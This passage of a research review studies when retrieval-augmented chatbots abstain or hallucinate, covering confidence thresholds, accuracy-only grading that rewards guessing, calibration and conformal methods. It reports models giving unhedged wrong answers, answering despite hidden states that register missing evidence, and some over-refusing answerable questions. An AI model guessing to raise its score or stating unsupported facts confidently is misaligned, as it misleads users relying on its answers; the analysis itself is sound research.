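The same 70% chance of being right therefore justifies an answer about opening hours but not one about a withdrawal limit. This is a form of Chow's rule, which is to answer only when the probability of being correct exceeds a threshold set by how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with no answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

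Abstaining also carries a penalty, *c*, if the customer then has to phone the bank. This lowers the threshold for answering to (*L* − *c*) / (1 + *L*). With *L* = 9 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 0.8.

The rule works only if the probability of a correct answer is calibrated. With *L* = 5, the threshold is 0.83. A developer who applied it to the sufficiency scores in the table of 200 questions would let the chatbot answer the 100 questions scored 0.9. Only 80% of those answers are correct, so the chatbot would lose an average of 0.2 points per answer.

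### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is 0 and a model should always answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests grade models this way, giving 0 points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with no idea of someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so it scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining. Under this grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine graded answers only as right or wrong, and the other gave partial credit for admitting ignorance.

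Developers choose training methods and models partly by such scores, which favors models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

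They also trace the wrong guesses to a model's initial training, in which it learns to predict text. This training tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If the training text usually gives a date after "was born on", the model will usually give one too, even when it cannot know which date is right. They prove, under simplified assumptions, that the rate of hallucination (here meaning any plausible falsehood) is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce these errors by teaching the model to abstain, but accuracy scores discourage abstaining.

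Retrieval supplies many missing facts but doesn't change the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that grading by accuracy still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer, as in the bank's case.

Guessing raises accuracy by simple arithmetic, but it is harder to establish how much of today's hallucination results from this. OpenAI's web page about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations. One is a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, and the other is that human raters, whose judgments guide later training, prefer replies that agree with them.

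### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in each question. For a threshold *t*, the prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. This penalty, found by solving the threshold formula for *L*, is 3 points when *t* = 0.75 and 9 when *t* = 0.9. They want to add such rules to the main benchmarks because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

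The 2026 version tests how this would affect a developer's choices. Four models answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without a safeguard in which the model writes two answers and abstains if they are inconsistent.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary question: without → with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1: without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
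| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduces errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. Scoring with the stated penalty would lead the same developer to adopt it.

Most of this reversal comes from the penalty rather than from telling the models about it. When the researchers deducted a point for each wrong answer without telling the models, the safeguard still improved all four scores, raising GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Telling GPT-5 about the penalty did have some effect, raising its score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18.

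However, they don't use it enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models abstained more, but without the safeguard they still scored below zero, worse than a program that always abstains, which would score zero.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found even less response to the stated penalty. They varied it from 0.1 to 100 points and asked models for an answer and their confidence in it. The models answered almost every question, even at penalties where they should mostly have abstained. Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold *L* / (1 + *L*) themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the scores of all ten models they list. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

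But all ten scores stayed below zero, because the right rule can't make up for a badly calibrated confidence estimate. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 0.89 on these questions, with an ECE of 0.50.

Moon tested whether models abstain because of the threshold or because of the prompt's wording, using four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention. The threshold had little effect even when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct. A model can therefore abstain often without accounting for how serious an error would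 be.

Abstention is related to confidence, though. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's confidence, computed from its token probabilities, was the best predictor of whether it abstained. It abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%. GPT-4o thus seems to have its own confidence threshold, but instructions may not change it to the level requested. Moon cites a finding that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of only 10%.

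For a bank, the practical conclusion is to apply the threshold in ordinary program code rather than leave it to the model. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold and that the harm of an error depends on the situation, but a bank has an advantage over the designers of general benchmarks because it knows roughly what a wrong withdrawal limit would cost. These experiments used questions without supplied passages, so they don't show how retrieved evidence would affect the models' decisions.

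### The threshold implied by MTRAG's score

MTRAG's conditioned score, described earlier, gives a correct abstention 1 point and an answer to an answerable question its quality score. All other combinations of answering and abstaining earn 0. Let *r* be the probability that the question is answerable and *q* the expected quality of the answer if it is. Answering then earns *r* · *q* on average and abstaining earns 1 − *r*, so answering pays when

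*r* > 1 / (1 + *q*).

| Expected quality *q* | Answer when the probability of answerability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 |

For example, if *q* = 0.5 and there is a 60% chance that the question is answerable, answering earns 0.30 and abstaining 0.40.

Under this rule, a system that writes worse answers should abstain more often, even if it is just as good at judging its evidence. The threshold also depends on the quality metric. GPT-4o scores 0.48 on the metric that compares wording, which gives a threshold of 0.68, but the language-model judges score it 0.81, which gives a threshold of 0.55.

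The rule also can't represent a case in which errors are very harmful. It implies an error penalty of *L* = 1/*q*, which is 2 when *q* = 0.5. A bank that considers a wrong limit nine times as bad as a correct answer is good would want a threshold of 0.9, but MTRAG implies a threshold that high only for a system whose answers are nearly worthless. A chatbot tuned to maximize the score would therefore answer too readily for the bank.

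The formula also shows when guessing scores higher than abstaining after a failed search. Suppose a chatbot finds nothing useful but still estimates an 85% chance that the question is answerable from the collection, and that a guess from memory would get a quality score of 0.2. Guessing then scores 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 on average, while abstaining scores 0.15.

### Coverage and selective accuracy

A developer who can't estimate *L* can instead compare the coverage and selective accuracy at each threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. These are the figures for the 200 invented questions.

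| Questions the system answers | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 125 of 200 (62.5%) |
| Score of 0.6 or more | 75% | 105 of 150 (70%) |
| Score of 0.9 | 50% | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The bank could choose the third row for withdrawal limits and the first for opening hours. The trade-off depends only on how the scores rank the questions, so a developer can compare detectors this way without calibrating them. But choosing a threshold from the table requires labeled questions like those customers will ask.

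Abstaining whenever a detector finds the passages insufficient discards the answers that models would still get right. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer, a method they call selective generation. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. This would have been too expensive for closed models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each.

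A logistic regression then combines the two signals:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w₁* · confidence + *w₂* · sufficient + *b*))),

where "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and training sets the weights *w₁* and *w₂* and the constant *b* to separate correct answers from hallucinations, which here means wrong answers. With invented weights of 3, 1.5 and −2, an answer with a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.87 if the passages are sufficient and 0.60 if they are not. At a threshold of 0.7, the system would give the first answer and withhold the second.

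On HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label improved Gemma 27B's selective accuracy by over 10% at the strictest thresholds, compared with using confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was over 5% at around 70% coverage. For Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, the label had a weight of 0 in the regression. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and Joren and colleagues think its confidence already identified most of the errors, leaving little for the label to improve.

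The method is designed to produce correct answers, so if confidence is high enough, the system can answer even when the retrieved passages are insufficient. That suits a general assistant. The bank could also require a minimum sufficiency score and accept that its chatbot would answer fewer questions.

### How retrieved passages distort confidence

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy when they are given retrieved passages. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, giving them three Wikipedia passages per question and asking for an answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%. Averaged over four datasets, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the retriever. An ECE of 0.4 could mean that a model is 90% confident on average but right only half the time.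 The confidence scores also separated correct from incorrect answers poorly, with average AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.68.

Liu and colleagues tested what the passages contribute by starting with one passage that supported the correct answer and adding two unhelpful ones. They ran the test with two of the models on two datasets.

| Added passages | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
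| Support a wrong answer | About the same | Rose by 31.6% and 35.1% | Fell by 9.1% and 16.1% |
| On the topic, without the answer | Rose | Rose | Fell by 4.6% and 10.7% |
| Unrelated | Rose | Rose moderately | Fell by 8.6% and 15.7% |

The first percentage in each cell is for Llama 3.1 8B and the second for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The models' confidence hardly changed when passages conflicted, although it should have fallen. Even unrelated passages made the models more confident, as if the amount of text counted as evidence. In the bank's case, the page on blocking a lost card could therefore raise the chatbot's confidence in a limit that the page doesn't mention. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because one of the three passages always contained the answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the unhelpful ones.

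Liu and colleagues trained models on about 2,000 examples in which a model first judges each passage and then states its confidence. This improved ECE by 10.9% on the dataset used for training and by 8.0% on others. But when no passage is helpful, their method requires the model to ignore them all and answer from memory, with the confidence it would have had without them. That may produce a well-calibrated probability that the answer is correct, but a bank chatbot should abstain in this case.

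Retrieval can also improve confidence judgments if it finds the right evidence. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), models had to assign the correct level of confidence to scientific claims. Online search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. This task differs from a chatbot's because the model was rating claims, not its own answers. The search also usually seems to have found the relevant evidence, whereas chatbots have to estimate their confidence when a search has not.

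*When to Trust* (2026) describes a method for reducing overconfidence in systems that retrieve from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). The method uses counterfactual prompts to test how much an answer depends on the quality of the retrieved facts and of the model's reasoning, then rescores the candidate answers. It reduced overconfidence on two datasets without lowering accuracy.

### Conformal methods

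The threshold formula assumes that the probabilities are right. Conformal methods instead set the threshold from past errors, and guarantee a chosen error rate even if the underlying scores are badly calibrated. A developer takes *n* labeled examples, computes for each how poorly the correct answer fits according to the model, and sorts these misfit scores. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest, where

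*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the accepted error rate. The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. For a new question, the system keeps every candidate answer whose misfit is at or below the threshold, and this set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time.

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies this to checking claims against passages. An entailment model rates how strongly each passage supports or refutes the claim, and the method sets separate thresholds for support and refutation. The system abstains if no passage meets either threshold. With α = 0.1 and fewer than nine labeled claims for one of the thresholds, *k* is larger than *n* and that threshold is infinite, so every passage passes and the system never abstains.

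The threshold here guarantees a limit on how often the system dismisses genuine support, but a passage that doesn't support the claim can still pass. For example, the system might accept the bank's page on the domestic limit as support for the claim that the daily limit abroad is €500. The method in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) guarantees that its set of possible answers omits the correct one in at most a share α of cases, but this is of limited use to a customer if the set contains both €300 and €500.

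Other methods limit errors directly, but they differ in which errors they count. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that some earlier work bounds the probability that a system both answers and is wrong. A chatbot that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong keeps that probability at 5%, even though half of its answers are wrong. The paper aims to bound the error rate among answered questions, which is what a customer reading a reply would care about. Free-text answers are also difficult to handle because they can be worded in many ways. Some methods therefore handle only multiple-choice questions, while others use a looser definition of "correct" that can accept incomplete or misleading answers.

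All these guarantees need an assumption about the data, usually exchangeability. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines this as every ordering of the examples being equally probable, so a new question must not differ systematically from the labeled ones. Exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independent examples from one distribution, and *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) notes that variants exist for non-exchangeable data. A bank breaks the assumption when it launches a card that none of the labeled questions mention. Even when the assumption holds, the standard guarantee is an average over all questions. A chatbot could meet a 10% error limit overall while making most of its errors on questions about withdrawals abroad.

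### New collections and later turns

A threshold can fail on new questions even if the model and the detector stay the same. Moon recalibrated models' confidence in their own answers using TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, then applied the recalibration to PopQA, whose subjects range from well-known to obscure. With a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than if they had always abstained. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious but still useful. Thresholds therefore seem most dangerous when developers set them on easy questions and use them on harder ones.

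Later turns are probably such a case, since retrieval in MTRAG was much worse after the first question. Suppose the passages are sufficient for 80% of first questions and 45% of later ones, and a given detector score is twice as common when passages are sufficient as when they are not. Doubling the initial odds for each group gives the odds of sufficiency at that score, which can then be converted to a probability.

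| Turn | Odds before the score | Odds after the score | Probability of sufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 : 20 = 4 | 8 | 89% |
| Later | 45 : 55 ≈ 0.82 | 1.64 | 62% |

If the bank requires a probability of 75%, the chatbot should answer the first question and abstain on the later one, even though the detector gave both the same score. A developer who tested only first questions would set the threshold too low for the rest of the conversation. Errors in rewriting follow-up questions may also change the scores. MTRAG's figures measure retrieval, not calibration, so the size of the effect is unknown.

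The obvious remedy is to label questions from the bank's own collection, including later turns, and to calibrate each group separately. This may not take many labels. In Moon's test of one model with 7 billion parameters, calibrating on 100 labeled questions made a threshold of 0.75 do worse than always abstaining. Calibrating on 200 made it do better, and using all 2,540 helped only slightly more. The developer should repeat the calibration after replacing the model. In all four model families that Moon studied, training on human or automated preferences increased overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by an average of 9.3 percentage points but hardly changed accuracy.

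## How insufficient evidence leads to confident hallucination

Detectors and thresholds are worth the effort only if misjudged evidence causes a large share of hallucinations. The usual argument that it does has four premises.

1. Retrieval often returns passages that don't contain the answer.
2. The system doesn't register the gap, or registers it without acting on it.
3. It therefore answers when it should abstain.
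4. Many of these answers are wrong, yet their wording is as confident as that of well-supported ones.

If the bank's chatbot gives the domestic limit of €500 to a customer who asked about withdrawals abroad, its error fits the argument that insufficient evidence leads to confident hallucination. But insufficient evidence would explain few hallucinations overall if the retrieved passages were usually sufficient, or if models made most of their errors even with sufficient passages.

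### How often passages fall short

In 2024, Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer 500 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions. It rated the passages insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. Passages for FreshQA were rated sufficient much more often, because people had picked web pages that supported the answers. The researchers cut each context at 6,000 tokens, but this doesn't explain the MuSiQue result, since allowing 10,000 made almost no difference.

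The figure may be too high. The questions in this subset are meant to be answerable from the 20 passages that MuSiQue supplies with each one. Joren and colleagues checked their rater on 115 cases from four other datasets, so its accuracy on MuSiQue is uncertain. The passages a deployed chatbot retrieves, however, may not contain the answer. In MTRAG, the top five results contained less than half of the relevant passages on turns after the first.

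### Abstention with and without passages

Joren and colleagues also compared how often three leading models of 2024 abstained before and after receiving passages.

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some fall in abstention is expected, since retrieval is supposed to let models answer more questions. If these figures come from the MuSiQue sample, a model that relied only on the passages should have abstained on about 55% of the questions. Claude abstained at close to that rate, though possibly on the wrong questions. Gemini abstained far less often. Even if all its abstentions were correct, it answered at least two thirds of the questions whose passages were insufficient. GPT-4o answered at least 44% of them.

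Gemini's 100% abstention rate is an odd baseline. The model could presumably have answered some of the questions, so the rate probably reflects its response to the prompt more than its knowledge.

The effect on wrong answers was larger still for Gemma, a smaller Google model. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a summary of the same research, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The first figure seems to cover all questions and the second only a harder subset, but that alone can't account for the rise. Even if every wrong answer without context had come from the 55.4% of MuSiQue questions with insufficient passages, Gemma would have been wrong on only 18% of that subset. Rashtchian and Juan suggest, as a possible explanation rather than a measured result, that additional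 context makes the model more confident.

Thakur and colleagues found the opposite effect on their *Minecraft* questions: a single search made models abstain far more often. They counted only unanswerable questions, and their models rarely admitted ignorance before searching, whereas Joren and colleagues counted all questions, and two of their three models abstained on most of them before retrieval. Retrieval therefore doesn't always make models less willing to abstain. The consistent finding is that models given passages still answer many questions that the passages can't answer.

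### Searching for answers that do not exist

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested whether search makes models worse at recognizing unanswerable questions. They collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and paired similar answerable and unanswerable questions so that models couldn't use length or subject as a clue. Some unanswerable questions were about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or were underspecified ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

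Nine models answered with and without access to Wikipedia, which they could search up to ten times per question.

| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstentions on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| – unknown answer | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| – false premise | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| – underspecified | 27.7% | 22.0% |

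Xie and colleagues describe these changes as a 24.0% gain in answer accuracy and a 12.8% loss in abstention. Those percentages are relative; the absolute changes are 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

Most of the drop in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which abstained on only 27.5% of unanswerable questions when it could search. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. For more capable models, the low abstention rate without search matters more than the effect of adding search, since they answered nearly half of the unanswerable questions either way.

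Neither more searching nor more reasoning made OpenAI's o4-mini better at abstaining. Its answer accuracy rose most with the first search and stopped improving after about seven searches, while its abstention kept getting worse. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct response, and abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%.

The source of the passages also had some effect. Six of the models abstained on 50.2% of unanswerable questions when they searched a current copy of Wikipedia, 50.1% with a noisy collection of web pages that excluded Wikipedia, 47.9% with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 46.5% with live web search. Xie and colleagues suggest that consistently poor results may help a model recognize that a question has no answer, whereas the open web gives mixed signals.

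The content of the passages made a far larger difference. A language model sorted the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none, for example by stating that something is unknown. The six models abstained on 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when a search returned only documents that seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when it returned only documents that indicated there was none.

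Such documents made up only 13% to 22% of the results, because people mostly write about what is known. The comparison may exaggerate their effect, since the searches that returned only these documents may have been for the questions easiest to recognize as unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents of this kind per question to the collection, abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. They think the new documents ranked too low or had too little influence alongside the others. A bank could still try a simpler version by stating on its price list that the page does not cover limits abroad.

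Earlier turns also influence whether a chatbot abstains. In the study, GPT-4o-mini received the same final question at the end of conversations of one to nine turns. After a series of answerable questions, it became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable one. After a series of unanswerable questions, its abstention stayed stable or improved slightly. A bank customer who has received four good answers may therefore be more likely to get a made-up fifth, and retrieval also tends to be worse by then. This result comes from one older model, but the pattern is plausible for others because a chatbot's previous replies serve as examples in its prompt.

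Changing the prompt increased abstention by much more than search had reduced it. Telling the six models that abstention was a valid response raised their abstention rate from 50.2% to 60.2%, and showing them examples raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points. The models abstained more often without gaining any new ability, so at least some over-answering seems to be a default behavior that prompting can change.

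None of these questions closely resembles the one about the bank's missing limit. No search could find the winner of a future World Cup, but the bank's limit may be in a document that the retriever missed. The study tests whether search encourages models to answer unanswerable questions in general. It does not measure how often they overlook an ordinary gap in a collection.

### How confident the wrong answers sound

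Joren and colleagues sorted replies into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but did not record how confident the replies sounded. Xie and colleagues provide better evidence of confident answering because they counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or included essential caveats. By this measure, the models with search gave unhedged answers to about 52% of the unanswerable questions.

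Two earlier results support this indirectly. Unhelpful passages didn't lower models' stated confidence in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and Mohammadi found that models sometimes left out qualifications that were in the text they were given. There is therefore good evidence that unsupported answers often sound confident. Whether they sound exactly as confident as supported answers is less clear, because showing that would require a direct comparison of the wording.

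### Why related passages lead to answers

Models may hallucinate because a related passage makes a question look answerable. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) tested this by giving three models the same questions with different passages. A "relevant" passage contained the answer or information that directly supported it. A "distracting" passage resembled the question but didn't help answer it, and a "random" passage was retrieved for another question. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA questions that it couldn't answer without a passage.

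| Passage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 65.2% | 27.8% | 7.0% |
| Distracting | 0.7% | 25.1% | 74.2% |
| Random | 0% | 1.9% | 98.1% |

Gemma gave a wrong answer 13 times as often with a distracting passage as with a random one. When the answer is missing, a bank's retriever almost always returns distracting passages.

A distracting passage can also cause an error that the model wouldn't otherwise have made. On questions that Gemma had answered correctly without passages, it answered incorrectly 29.7% of the time after reading a distracting passage, and correctly only 8.5% of the time. This is some of the clearest evidence for the causal argument, since only the context changed.

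Yeh and Li then examined the models' hidden states for the last token of the prompt. Random passages moved the final hidden state far from where it was for the question alone, and models tended to abstain more when the shift was larger. In Llama 4, the states for random passages separated from the others around layer 23. Those for relevant and distracting passages stayed mixed until about layer 35 and still overlapped at the end. The model thus seems to detect an off-topic passage fairly early, but to have much more difficulty identifying one that is on topic but lacks the answer.

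Much of Gemma's abstention came from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When given distracting passages, the version without this training gave wrong answers to 72.4% of the questions it couldn't answer on its own, compared with 25.1% for the tuned version. Later training can instead encourage unsupported answers if it rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, or if its examples contain hallucinations, as in Wizard of Wikipedia.

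### Instructions and missing facts

Another proposed mechanism is that the prompt pushes a model to use its passages even when they don't help. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) provides evidence against a simple version of this idea. Researchers told a model to answer only from the context and gave it three true but off-topic passages. It abstained in all 147 runs, although it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without any context. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers without passages, but replied "Not enough information" when given search results that didn't contain the answer.

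The instruction stopped the model from answering from memory. The bank wants this when passages are off topic, but it leaves the model with nothing to check a misleading passage against. The study's explanation is that context "does not compete with parametric knowledge, it replaces it". This fits Setiawan's finding that an instruction to abstain works when the answer is missing but often fails when a passage supports a wrong answer. The risk of a wrong answer seems greatest when a passage contains something that looks like an answer.

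Models may also fill gaps from parametric knowledge, as GPT-4o did in MTRAG when it answered unanswerable questions that came with no passages. But parametric knowledge alone doesn't explain Gemma's errors in Yeh and Li's experiment. Gemma guessed more often with distracting passages than with random ones, and the rates should have been similar if it guessed whenever it lacked a fact. The distracting passages must have prompted the extra guesses, either by supplying a wrong answer or by making the model more likely to guess.

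Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism that could produce this willingness. Researchers traced how groups of internal signals, called features, influenced Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies. They found a circuit, active by default, that leads the model to say it has too little information. When a question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses the circuit and the model answers. For the unknown name Michael Batkin, the circuit stays active and the model declines.

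To test this explanation, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin. Claude then answered fairly consistently that he played chess. The same error can occur without intervention when a name is familiar but the model has little other information about the person. The name suppresses the refusal, and the model produces a plausible answer.

Related passages might have the same effect. The bank's five pages mention cards, withdrawals and limits, which could make the question seem familiar enough to suppress the refusal. That would explain how a model can start answering before checking that it has the requested fact. This is only a hypothesis, because Anthropic's experiments used questions without retrieved passages. Anthropic's method also captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

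### Recognizing a gap without acting on it

A model could answer without enough evidence either because it fails to detect the gap or because it detects it and answers anyway. Probes have found information about answerability in a model's hidden states even when its replies didn't reflect it. *Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters.

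The researchers paired each of 2,391 questions with three sets of five documents: one that contained the answer, one that didn't, and one that contained two conflicting answers. They replaced names in the documents with invented ones so that models couldn't get the expected answer from memory. They then trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of a single layer to tell the three situations apart.

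The classifier was right in 69% to 91% of cases, depending on the model. For most models, no prompt did much better than the 33% expected from guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the question and documents reached 36%, so obvious differences in vocabulary don't explain the first classifier's accuracy.

Not every model showed a gap between its hidden states and its replies. With its best prompt, gpt-oss-20b identified the right situation 82% of the time, the same as its classifier. In other models, some of the gap may come from the scoring, which searched replies of at most 64 tokens for particular expressions of refusal or conflict and so could miss a refusal in unusual words.

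Results from the three models that responded best to prompts show how much over-answering models might avoid by using this information better. Huq and colleagues averaged each model's results over four prompts and counted how often it answered when it should have refused or reported a conflict.

| Model | Wrongly answered: prompts | Wrongly answered: classifier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 28% | 8% | 71% |
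| OLMo 3.1 32B | 19% | 6% | 68% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 19% | 7% | 63% |

The models therefore already contained the information needed to avoid about two thirds of these errors. These still count as errors due to misjudged answerability, but fixing them requires the system to act on information it has rather than acquire it. The proportion is uncertain because the classifier learned from labeled examples of the same kind and the models did not. In a further test, changing the hidden state at the best layer changed the models' replies, which suggests that the information can influence what they write.

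Conflicting documents were harder than missing evidence for two of these models. With prompts, gpt-oss-20b recognized 94% of the insufficient sets but only 58% of the conflicting ones, while OLMo recognized 97% and 44%, respectively. OLMo also refused too often, so it handled only 41% of the answerable cases correctly. Mohammadi cites another 2026 benchmark on which models answered too often when evidence conflicted.

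Yeh and Li found that relevant and distracting passages remain hard to separate, which seems at odds with a classifier that is right 90% of the time. But Yeh and Li plotted the directions in which hidden states varied most, and a trained classifier can use a difference too small to appear in such a plot. Huq and colleagues also took their distracting documents from those for other questions in the dataset, so many were probably less similar to the right document than the bank's price list is to a page with the foreign limit.

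Larger models don't necessarily use the information better. In Chen and colleagues' test of 12 models, Qwen3 answered 53.7% of the cases with insufficient evidence at 0.6 billion parameters, 61.3% at 8 billion and 48.7% at 32 billion. The 14-billion-parameter version answered only 40.7%, but it also refused 27.0% of the cases it could have answered.

### Correct answers from insufficient passages

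One could object that over-answering often does no harm. In a study by Joren and colleagues, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context. The researchers found eight explanations for these correct answers.

| Explanation | Example | How the answer can be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | Whether the United States has a total eclipse this year | A guess has an even chance |
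| Limited choice | Which of two bands has more members | The model has few options to guess from |
| Missing link | Who first voiced the character in a series that includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* | The model infers that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series |
| Missing fact | An actress's role in *Married... with Children* | The model supplies the role from memory |
| Too many steps | How many cyclists won all three major women's tours in one year | The model combines long lists of events and winners |
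| Ambiguous question | The spouse of a cast member of *King of the Mountain*, without saying which one | The model guesses the intended reading |
| Rating error | – | The passages were sufficient, or the answer was wrong |
| Known without passages | – | The model learned the answer in training |

Joren and colleagues think most of these answers come from knowledge learned in training. Some of the answers remained after they excluded questions a model could answer without passages, so the passages must sometimes have helped without being sufficient.

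The objection is strongest when a model has learned the missing fact, because a general assistant should then use it. It is weaker when the model guesses correctly, because guessing produces errors on other questions. The cycling example may not involve over-answering. If the lists contain every event and winner, the passages support the answer and the rater failed to follow the steps.

These correct answers reduce the amount of error the argument can explain. If 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context were answered correctly, at most 38% to 65% were answered wrongly, because the remainder also includes abstentions. For a bank, though, the number of hallucinations stays the same, because an unsupported limit counts as one even if it turns out to be right.

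### Errors despite sufficient passages

Models also give wrong answers when the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question. In Joren and colleagues' tests, they usually did this more often than they abstained. Some of these errors came from disagreements between the passages and the answer key. In others, the model failed to combine facts or do the arithmetic, and in many the researchers couldn't identify the cause. A detector that correctly rates the passages as sufficient would not catch any of these errors.

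The share of wrong answers that come from questions with insufficient passages is

share = *u* · *wᵢ* / (*u* · *wᵢ* + (1 − *u*) · *wₛ*),

where *u* is the share of questions with insufficient passages, *wᵢ* the error rate on those questions and *wₛ* the error rate on the rest. Yeh and Li's figures for Gemma 3 27B give a rough idea of the result. For questions that the model couldn't answer alone, *wᵢ* is 25.1% with a distracting passage and *wₛ* is 27.8% with a relevant one. For questions it could answer alone, the rates are 29.7% and 6.5%.

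| Questions with insufficient passages | Share of errors, if the model knows the answer | Share of errors, if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 18% |
| 35% | 71% | 33% |
| 55% | 85% | 52% |

So even with the same model, misjudging whether the evidence can answer the question could account for less than a fifth of wrong answers or for most of them. If retrieval is good but the questions are difficult, the system needs a model that interprets the retrieved text more accurately. Better abstention would help more in a system that often retrieves the wrong pages.

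These percentages are only illustrative. Each prompt contained a single passage, and some relevant passages supplied only part of the answer, so the table may understate the role of insufficient evidence. Results also vary by model. Given distracting passages, Qwen3-Next-80B correctly answered 48.8% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer without a passage, compared with 8.4% for Gemma.

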